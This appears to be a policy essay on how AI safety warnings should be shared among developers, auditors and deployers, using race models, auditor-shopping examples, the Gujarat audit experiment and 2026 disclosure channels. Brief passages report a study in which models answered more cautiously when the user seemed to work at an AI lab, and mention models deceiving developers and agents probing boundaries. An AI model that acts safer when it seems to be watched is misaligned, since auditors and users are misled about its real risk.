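*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for every team. The model also includes enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival succeeding and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

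The danger depends on what the teams know. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing expects an even chance of winning, and with these numbers it gains nothing by cutting safety. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weaker ones take risks to compensate. A team with a capability of 1, for example, chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A team ahead by 0.2 therefore accepts an 80% chance of disaster, because a higher safety level would give its rival a reason to cut corners and overtake it.

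But the risk can be highest when each team knows only its own capability. If enmity is 0.5 and *µ* is only 0.4, the risk is 60% when teams know nothing, 82% when each knows only its own capability and 73% when both capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information in some situations and to keep it secret in others.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In its model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and a lead improves a state's odds by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. Public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the main example, the threshold is about 6, where a lead of 0.1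 gives a state a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives it 95%. Below that, luck matters more, so even close rivals have little to gain from cutting corners, and public information mainly shows weak states that they needn't take desperate risks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, so the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. They think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. In their opposite example, the public launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 led the United States to speed up its own programme. These examples fit the model but don't test it, because other things differed between the two races.

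Both models compare situations in which all the teams have the same kind of information, so the results are more about what teams know than which teams know it, and they don't show what happens when only one side is informed. The information is also about who is ahead rather than about a flaw, so the models apply to warnings mainly when a warning reveals a rival's position, for instance that a competitor will have to withdraw a product for a month.

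### Safety knowledge that encourages risk

A warning that includes a fix is closer to the kind of knowledge modeled in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). In that model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster, which both states consider worse than losing.

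Making the powerful version safer lowers the risk each time a state uses it, but it also makes states more willing to use it. This second effect, called risk compensation, can outweigh the first. In an example with fairly low enmity, one state starts ahead of the other. If each use of the powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold back until the one behind catches up, and even then use only the weaker version. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind still waits, but both use the powerful version if it catches up. Below about 17%, both use it at every stage. The overall risk of disaster is therefore higher just below each threshold than just above it. It is lowest when the powerful version is either very safe or so dangerous that nobody uses it.

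The same could happen with AI deployers. Suppose two of them are each holding back a feature because launching it would have a 20% chance of causing a serious incident. A safety finding cuts this to 10%, and both launch. The chance of at least one incident rises from zero to 19%. If both had already launched, the same finding would have cut that chance from 36% to 19%.

According to the summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* on the website of GovAI, a research organisation, safety improvements can backfire only when competitors are not already using the riskiest technologies. States are more likely to be using them already when enmity is high, so safety improvements are more likely to help then. Most AI warnings concern systems that are already running, so fixing them is much less likely to backfire. A warning about a product that a deployer has delayed for safety reasons needs more care. Stafford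 and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until they can make the technology much safer, instead of sharing a small improvement at once.

Selective sharing can also reduce risk. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader in a race shares some of its technical discoveries and a trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. In this model, the pact can sometimes enforce itself, which gives the leader a reason to inform a chosen rival.

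### When openness slows a race

Recent models are more favourable to openness. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If this risk is low, they race. If it is high, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and racing flat out is not. At intermediate levels, either can happen.

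Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's rival sees its progress only after a delay. A firm that abandons mutual restraint can build a lead before its rival notices, so for a range of intermediate risks, restraint survives only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator.

This is nearly the opposite of the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, probably because teams in that older model choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards. Firms in the newer model can watch each other and retaliate, so each has a reason to hold back as long as its rival does. AI companies are more like the firms in the newer model, since they release systems every few months and watch one another closely.

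*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares one developer's restraint with a rule that binds all developers. The model covers a "takeoff period", from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, this period lasts 18 months if three developers race and 69 months under a common rule, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If one developer alone slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow partway, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

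If every developer published its capability findings at once, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because they come late and leave things out. The 75% figure is an assumption from a worked example, not an estimate. The model also leaves users out of the developers' payoffs, so it can't show whether a cautious company would lose its customers. The model does support the idea that precautions achieve less when one competitor takes them than when all do.

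The models also differ on whether a warning that a disaster would be worse than expected slows anyone down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out of the decision to wait or deploy, so its size makes no difference. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a higher chance of disaster favours restraint because a leading firm that pauses reduces the danger to itself.

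A rival that gains a cautious competitor's customers may also have more money to spend. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but raises or lowers the risk depending on the size of the market. They also find that spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

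*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how people react to a rival's precautions. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps, compared with one for a safe choice, and paid more immediately. But it also added to the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

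Neither raising the maximum from 60% to 90% nor participants' general attitude to risk significantly affected how often they chose the unsafe option. Both results contradicted the researchers' predictions. In exploratory analyses, participants were more likely to act unsafely after their opponent had done so. They also tended to act unsafely when they were behind, but the evidence for this is weaker because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models.

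Participants were more likely to switch to the safe option after an opponent chose it. If deployers react the same way, a warned deployer's visible precautions might make an unwarned rival more careful too, which would offset some of the harm from customers who move to it. But the participants could see each other's choices and knew that both options were available. An unwarned deployer may see only that a competitor's service has become slower, and may not guess that there is a flaw.

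## When only some auditors receive warnings

An auditor can't fix a flaw in someone else's AI model, but it can look for one. If it has been warned about a particular jailbreak, it can try that jailbreak on every model it examines. If the jailbreak works, the auditor can refuse to approve the model, or approve it only for uses where the jailbreak would do little harm. An auditor that hasn't heard of the jailbreak may run its usual tests and miss the flaw.

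Even a warned auditor can miss a flaw. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 Transluce study in which models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they mean a model may look safer to an auditor than it is for ordinary users.

A developer can often choose its auditor, and if it wants approval more than it wants to find flaws, it has a reason to hire one that hasn't received the warning. Drivers have no similar choice over which of them hear about an accident.

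### How choice can cancel a warning

Suppose 20 out of 100 AI models share a flaw. Each developer needs approval from one auditor, and auditors approve every model in which they find no flaw. A warned auditor finds the flaw 90% of the time and an unwarned one 30% of the time. Developers withdraw any model that an auditor rejects, at no cost.

If no auditor is warned, auditors catch six of the 20 flawed models and approve the other 14. Now suppose a sender warns half of the auditors. If a regulator assigns auditors at random, the auditors catch 60% of the flawed models and approve only eight. But if developers choose their auditors and know which ones received the warning, every developer with a flawed model can choose an unwarned auditor. Detection then falls back to 30%, and auditors again approve 14 flawed models.

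So far the warning has not changed total harm. Harm rises only if users also trust approval more than they did before. Suppose a flawed model does 10 units of harm if users rely on its output and 2 units if they check the output by hand. Checking a model takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of harm, so it is worthwhile when the chance of a flaw is above 12.5%.

With no warning, 14 of the 94 approved models (about 15%) are flawed, so users check. If users hear that half of the auditors know about the flaw, they may assume that auditors now find it 60% of the time. They would then expect eight of 88 approved models (about 9%) to be flawed, and would stop checking.

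| Auditors | Flawed models approved | Do users check? | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None warned | 14 | Yes | 122 |
| Half warned, random assignment | 8 | No | 80 |
| Half warned, developers choose, users realise this | 14 | Yes | 122 |
| Half warned, developers choose, users don't realise this | 14 | No | 140 |

The increase from 122 to 140 comes entirely from misplaced trust, as did the increase for the deployers who took silence as a sign of safety.

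The example also assumes that every developer with a flawed model wants to avoid detection, but some would rather find the flaw before an attacker does. If half of the developers with flawed models chose warned auditors, the detection rate would be 60%, the same as with random assignment, and if more than half did, it would be higher.

To avoid warned auditors, developers also need to know which ones were warned. If they don't, choosing an auditor is no better for them than random assignment. Hidden car trackers similarly protected cars without them because thieves couldn't tell which cars had one. Keeping the list of warned auditors private may therefore help, though a developer could get some idea of who was warned from the tests an auditor proposes.

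Warning more auditors also helps, because each unwarned auditor can take only a limited number of clients. Suppose the sender warns 90% of auditors, and each auditor can handle only an equal share of the 100 models. The unwarned auditors can then take at most ten of the 20 flawed models, so detection is at least 60%.

If warned auditors lose clients, though, auditors have a reason not to sign up for warnings at all.

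### Trying another auditor

A developer that doesn't know who received the warning can still try again after a refusal. The table shows the chance that a flawed model never gets approval, assuming the developer picks each auditor at random and the auditors' results are independent.

| Auditors the developer can try | None warned | Half warned | All warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 60% | 90% |
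| Two | 9% | 36% | 81% |
| Three | 3% | 22% | 73% |

*Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) studies the same problem in lending. Each bank in the model runs its own imperfect test, and an applicant rejected by one bank can apply to another. The more banks there are, the more likely a bad applicant is to pass at least one test, so the quality of accepted applicants falls. An auditor may lose little or nothing when it approves a flawed model, whereas a bank bears the loss on a bad loan.

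Passing on the reasons for a refusal would help, because a second auditor that learns what the first one found is in effect warned. With half of the auditors warned at the start, this would raise the chance of stopping a flawed model over two attempts from 36% to 54%.

Developers could also hire several auditors and publish only the best report. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled this for credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. In their model, every agency's ratings are right on average, but the seller of an asset can collect several and disclose only the most favourable. The published ratings are then too high on average, and investors who don't allow for this pay too much. Sellers gain little from this when assets are simple, because the agencies mostly agree, but they gain more when assets are complex and ratings differ. More competition among agencies makes the bias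 worse.

A partial warning also makes auditors disagree more, because only some of them know where to look, and this increases what a developer can gain by shopping around. AI models are probably already closer to complex assets than to simple ones. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Two honest auditors could reach different conclusions about that risk even with the same information.

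Skreta and Veldkamp found that the bias shrinks if investors commission the ratings themselves. But that could destroy the market for ratings, because investors may not be willing to pay for them.

### Random assignment in Gujarat

The best evidence on assigning auditors comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, a randomly chosen half of the plants instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements as a check, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

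Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

This is strong evidence that the old system distorted reports, but it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved alone, because the plants got central payment and repeat checks at the same time. Those auditors also faced a different problem from unwarned AI auditors, since measuring smoke from a chimney requires no secret knowledge. Many seem to have reported whatever suited the client. Random assignment would stop AI developers from seeking out uninformed auditors, but a warned auditor that depends on its client for future work could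 still play down what it finds, so how auditors are paid matters too.

### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's safety controls work. The auditor's reports go to an independent committee of the company's board. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and reports that they have agreed to hire an auditor by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

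The companies hire their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could apparently meet its commitment with an auditor that had received no warnings. Desai also worries that customers could mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement, the same mistake that raised harm from 122 to 140. She runs a firm that sells AI audits and might gain from stricter standards, but she is right that the accord leaves these points undefined.

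Anthropic and OpenAI have already named evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models; SecureBio, which works on biological threats; and Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Mowshowitz considers them good choices but thinks the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

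Auditors are funded in different ways. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it says that pooled or government money would be better and that neither exists yet. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. METR is funded by donations, which it cannot accept from employees of frontier AI companies. AI companies do give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

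METR's funding makes it less dependent on clients than the Gujarat auditors were, but a developer can still withdraw METR's access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors who work alongside a company's staff will find it harder to criticise them.

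These are good reasons to doubt the auditors' independence, but they don't show that any company has picked an auditor for its ignorance. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose METR, which has worked with several leading developers and is probably among the better-informed auditors. The accord, as Mascellino describes it, also doesn't require an auditor's approval to release a model, so a company gains less from finding a lenient auditor. It may still want a favourable report to show customers.

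### What auditors can tell each other

An auditor that finds a flaw in one developer's model could warn the auditors of every other developer. Confidentiality rules often limit this. Under the strictest rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved have access to information about unreleased models, which they discuss only by codename. This makes leaks less likely, but it could also prevent two METR teams examining different companies' models from learning what each other has found.

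Auditors have more freedom to publish their conclusions than the evidence behind them. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of the six METR evaluators it has given employee-like access, but can remove some of the details. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose the fact that Anthropic had made redactions.

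That assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic might treat a security flaw differently. But if it published only a conclusion, other auditors would learn that a problem existed but not how to test for it. METR followed a similar procedure for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

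Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest involves limited access and resembles the outside testing that AI labs already use, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Stating the level would help users judge how much to trust an approval. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors", like the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Such a body could repeat some of the tests, as the technicians did in Gujarat.

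Few organisations are qualified to audit the most advanced models, so a sender could probably warn all of them. That would remove the advantage of choosing an unwarned auditor, and it would be much easier than warning every deployer. The main obstacle would be getting permission to share the details.

### When different information helps

Giving auditors different information can also help, because they may then catch different flaws. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists independent methods and additional expertise among the benefits of outside assessments.

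Suppose a model has two flaws, A and B, and two auditors examine it. As before, an auditor finds a flaw 90% of the time if warned about it and 30% of the time if not.

| Warnings | Chance that someone finds A | Chance that someone finds B |
|---|---|---|
| Both auditors warned about A | 99% | 51% |
| One warned about A, the other about B | 93% | 93% |
| Both warned about A and B | 99% | 99% |

If the sender can give each auditor only one warning, it should give them different ones. Telling both auditors everything is better still, unless they lack the time to search properly for both flaws. If looking for two flaws cut each auditor's chance of finding each one to 70%, together they would find each flaw 91% of the time, slightly less often than if each had looked for only one.

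These figures assume that the auditors' misses are independent. If both run the same standard tests, they may miss the same flaws, and the second auditor would then catch few that the first missed.

The developer must also be required to address both auditors' findings. If it needs only one approval and its model has only flaw A, it can hire the auditor that knows about flaw B, and the chance of detection falls to 30%. Anthropic and OpenAI have each hired several evaluators, which should help them find more flaws as long as they can't ignore or hide the least favourable report.

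## Who receives AI warnings now, and how recipients can be chosen

Most formal channels for AI warnings run between large developers, or from a developer to a government. Deployers usually depend on the supplier of their model or software to warn them, as LiteLLM's customers did in October 2026.

### Warnings between developers

In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers only member firms and information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, the same three kinds as in the Forum's later brief. In May 2026 the Forum listed the participating firms as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

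The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security flaws, and that this has helped them make their models safer. It doesn't give figures for how many warnings members sent or how quickly recipients acted, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the exchange has prevented.

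A small membership makes sense for flaws that only a developer can fix, because a developer that fixes its model protects every deployer using it, and six firms are less likely to leak the information than thousands. But the agreement's permitted uses include improving safeguards and testing models, not warning customers. A deployer that could have checked its records for signs of an attack may never hear of the flaw. Developers outside the group, such as SpaceXAI, are also left out, even though a jailbreak written for one company's model sometimes works on another's. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies, and in May it was still working on this.

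Members can also use the channel to protect their business. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have used the Forum to share information about rivals that train cheaper models on the outputs of the three companies' models.

### Reports to governments

Three laws require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

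| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | In force for these models since August 2025 |

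If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, SB 53 shortens the deadline to 24 hours, and the developer can report it to the police or another public safety agency. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, sets more exact deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

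Many useful warnings would never go through these channels. SB 53 mostly covers events that have already hurt someone and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The law normally wouldn't cover a jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone misuses it.

None of the three laws requires the authority to pass a report on to other deployers. California's office may share reports with other parts of government, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised yearly summary. The summary could help deployers prepare for future incidents, but it comes too late to protect them from the ones it describes.

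Shorter deadlines wouldn't solve this, and the Forum argues that they make reports less reliable because developers haven't had time to find the cause. It also warns that firms will share less with one another if sharing a finding can trigger a duty to report it. The Forum's members are among the firms these laws regulate, so they have an interest in light rules. Still, the concern about accuracy is reasonable, since a false alarm sent to thousands of deployers could do as much harm as the false traffic alerts did. An authority could reduce both problems by forwarding only protective advice, without the developer's name or its early theories about the cause.

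### Channels that might reach deployers

MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, launched a scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents in October 2024. Any organisation could submit an incident, and MITRE would share anonymised reports with approved members. MITRE said it would consider submitters for membership, so a deployer with no incidents to report may have had less chance of learning about incidents elsewhere.

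The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Such centres usually serve one industry, such as health care, but this would be the first not tied to a particular sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, plans for the centre were still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", and an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, did not know when it would be finished (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026).

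The government opened a different body, Gold Eagle, in July 2026. White House (2026) describes it as a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws, decides which are most urgent and coordinates the fixes. It mainly handles flaws that AI models find in ordinary software, not misuse of the models themselves. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that Gold Eagle discloses flaws through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University and aims to get checked information quickly to software makers, government agencies and companies that operate the affected systems.

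Gold Eagle is one of the few channels meant to reach organisations that merely use a product. But Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) found it unclear at launch how companies would join or how the clearinghouse would protect sensitive details. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to patch first.

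Under the order that created Gold Eagle, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers can also work with the government to select "trusted partners" for early access to models with advanced cyber abilities. One stated purpose of this access is to make critical infrastructure more secure, but the order gives no criteria for choosing between candidates. It separately directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. A list based on size would miss organisations like these.

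The proposal closest to a warning service for AI deployers is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. A group of more than 120 technology organisations brought together by Nvidia published the draft plan in August 2026. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that members would disclose incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would promptly notify any organisation affected. It could also publish tests and detection rules for anyone to use. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that near misses would be the most valuable part, because nobody publishes cases where an AI agent probes a boundary and fails to get through.

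Firms also worry that sharing information could get them into legal trouble. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects US companies from some lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats, but it is due to expire on December 11, 2026 (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). Associations of infrastructure operators have asked Congress to extend it for another ten years (Geller, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026). A new federal council for infrastructure companies lacks the liability protection that its predecessor offered (Health-ISAC, *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*). Without legal protection, a company might share information only with the few partners it has contracts with, even if others are at risk.

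### Whom to warn first

Suppose a tool that answers customers' questions has a flaw that lets attackers read private records. Its maker will publish a fix in two weeks and can warn some organisations privately before then. The table gives invented figures for the tool's deployers.

| Deployers | Number | Expected loss each, if attackers know of the flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 200 | $250,000 | $50 million |
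| Large retailers | 40 | $200,000 | $8 million |
| Small shops | 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 million |

Five hosting companies run the tool for 150 of the clinics, 30 each, and the other 50 clinics run it themselves. Attackers have a 10% chance of finding the flaw on their own during the two weeks, so if the maker warns nobody, the expected loss is $6.8 million. An organisation warned early protects itself at once, and a hosting company protects all its clinics. Each organisation warned has a 0.5% chance of leaking a description of the flaw. If the maker sends only a protective setting, without describing the flaw, the chance is 0.1%.

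| Who gets the early warning | Expected loss if it describes the flaw | Expected loss if it contains only the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $6.8 million | $6.8 million |
| 40 large retailers | $15.8 million | $8.1 million |
| Five hosting companies | $3.7 million | $3.2 million |
| Hosting companies and the other 50 clinics | $5.7 million | $2.7 million |
| All of these and the retailers | $4.4 million | $1.8 million |

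Warning the retailers first is the worst choice in the table, although they are probably the maker's most valuable customers. It adds 40 possible leaks and protects only $8 million of the $68 million at stake. Warning one hosting company adds one possible leak and protects clinics that could lose a combined $7.5 million.

An AI maker should start with the deployers that can prevent the most expected loss relative to the leak risk they add. How much loss a deployer can prevent depends on how exposed it is, how much harm an attack would do there, whether the deployer can act in time and how many others it protects. A severity rating for flaws covers only some of these factors. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed rating jailbreaks by what an attacker gains, how broadly they work and how easy they are to use. A jailbreak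 with a high rating may still do little harm at a shop whose chatbot can't open customer records.

Choosing recipients by likely loss also limits the harm from displacement, because attackers who leave the clinics find less valuable records at the shops. However, the maker has to keep a list of its most vulnerable customers, which attackers would like to have. The maker should also count losses to the deployers' patients and customers. If it counts only the deployers' own losses, it will tend to favour large companies again.

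### How many to warn

Warning more organisations can increase the expected loss. When the warning describes the flaw, warning the 50 independent clinics as well as the five hosting companies raises the expected loss from $3.7 million to $5.7 million. Warning everyone would bring it to zero, provided that all 1,095 recipients acted before a leak could do harm. The maker should therefore either keep the early group very small or reach everyone quickly.

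The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin gave another argument for a small group, besides the risk of leaks, in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, people want their actions to suit the true state of the world, but also to match what others do. Each person has a private estimate of the truth, and everyone sees the same public one. Because the public estimate is a good guide to what others will do, people give it more weight than its accuracy justifies, so an error in it misleads everyone at once.

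Let *r*, between 0 and 1, be how much people care about matching others, and let *q* be the accuracy (one over the variance of the error) of the public estimate divided by that of a private one. In equilibrium, people give the public estimate a weight of *q*/(*q* + 1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.75 and *q* is 0.2, the weight is 44%, whereas someone who cared only about the truth would give it 17%. Group harm in the model is the average squared distance between people's actions and the truth, and telling everyone does more harm than telling no one whenever *q* is less than 2*r* − 1.

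In *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination* (2008), Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann changed one assumption by letting the sender show the public estimate to only some people. Those who see it can no longer count on everyone else following it, so they rely on it less. Cornand and Heinemann concluded that the sender should always make the estimate as accurate as possible but should sometimes limit who sees it. The best share of people to show it to is (1 + *q*)/(3*r*), or everyone if that is more than 1.

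The table shows the harm when *r* is 0.75, counting the harm with nobody told as 1.

| Accuracy of the public estimate | Nobody told | Best share told | Everyone told |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of a private estimate's | 1.00 | 0.93 (53% told) | 1.30 |
| The same | 1.00 | 0.67 (89% told) | 0.68 |
| Double | 1.00 | 0.41 (everyone) | 0.41 |

Limiting the audience matters only in the top row, where the public estimate is poor. In a 2006 comment, Lars Svensson similarly objected that Morris and Shin's model favours openness under realistic assumptions. Public information that is at least as accurate as private information is never worse than none, because 2*r* − 1 is always less than 1. Someone who has reproduced a jailbreak knows far more about it than most deployers do, so the model gives little reason to keep a confirmed flaw from them, and more reason to withhold an early rumour.

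The model also applies only when people care more about matching one another than about being right. Hospitals might meet this condition if they suspend an AI tool because other hospitals have done so and they fear blame for keeping it. Deployers that compete for places at a review desk don't meet it, because they would rather do something different from everyone else. Morris and Shin also assume that matching others brings the group no benefit. Matching can benefit deployers as a group, because attackers may have no vulnerable targets left if everyone patches at once.

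*Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (2017), by Sanmay Das, Emir Kamenica and Renee Mirka, is a better starting point for crowding. They showed that a well-chosen way of revealing road conditions can reduce congestion. In this approach, the sender commits to a rule for what to tell people under each set of conditions. People know the rule and follow a recommendation only if it is in their interest.

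For example, suppose 100 deployers use the same model, which has a 20% chance of a serious flaw. Staying with the model costs a deployer 10 if it is flawed and nothing if it is sound. Switching to a shared review desk costs each user 2, plus 0.1 for every deployer using it. If no deployer learns whether the model is flawed, they all stay with it, at an average cost of 2. If they all learn of a real flaw, 80 of them switch to the desk, which raises its cost to 10 as well, so the average across flawed and sound cases is still 2.

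Suppose that when the flaw is real, the sender recommends the desk to 40 deployers picked at random and advises the rest to stay. When there is no flaw, the sender advises everyone to stay. If the flaw is real, the 40 lose 6 each and the rest lose 10, which brings the overall average loss down to 1.68. A deployer advised to stay knows there is still a 13% chance of a flaw, but she follows the advice because her expected loss is about 1.3 if she stays and about 2.6 if she moves to the desk.

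This scheme knowingly sends 60 deployers back to a flawed model. Until they find out, they can't check their records or take other precautions, and afterwards they may never trust the sender again. The subjects in Lu's experiment also ignored about a quarter of such recommendations. If the desk can limit its own intake, the sender can tell all 100 deployers the truth and let the desk accept 40 of them, with the same harm from crowding. Withholding a warning to prevent crowding therefore makes sense only if nobody can ration the fallback directly.

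### How long the others wait

Whether it is worth extending an embargo, as LiteLLM did, depends on how many deployers use the extra time to protect themselves.

Suppose a maker has privately sent a fix to all its customers, and 300 deployers haven't installed it. If the maker publishes today, attackers will reach a third of the 300 before they install it. If it waits, there is a 1% chance each day that attackers learn of the flaw first and reach everyone who is still exposed. Waiting another day reduces the expected number of victims only if at least six deployers install the fix that day. If attackers have a 5% chance each day, at least 28 must install it.

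Installations usually come quickly at first and then slow down, so the first days of an embargo tend to be worth more than the last. A maker that counts installations can publish when the rate falls below the threshold instead of on a date set at the start. It should publish at once if it sees attackers using the flaw.

A longer wait gives slow recipients time to patch before attackers can study the fix. Deployers outside the group stay exposed during that time and may take the silence to mean they are safe. The longer wait also gives recipients more time to leak the warning, and a longer advantage over competitors who don't know why they should be taking precautions.

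### The flaw or only the protection

In the clinic example, a maker that sends a full description of the flaw does best to warn only the five hosting companies if it can't reach everyone. If it sends the setting without describing the flaw, it should add the other clinics and then the retailers, because each recipient adds little risk of a leak.

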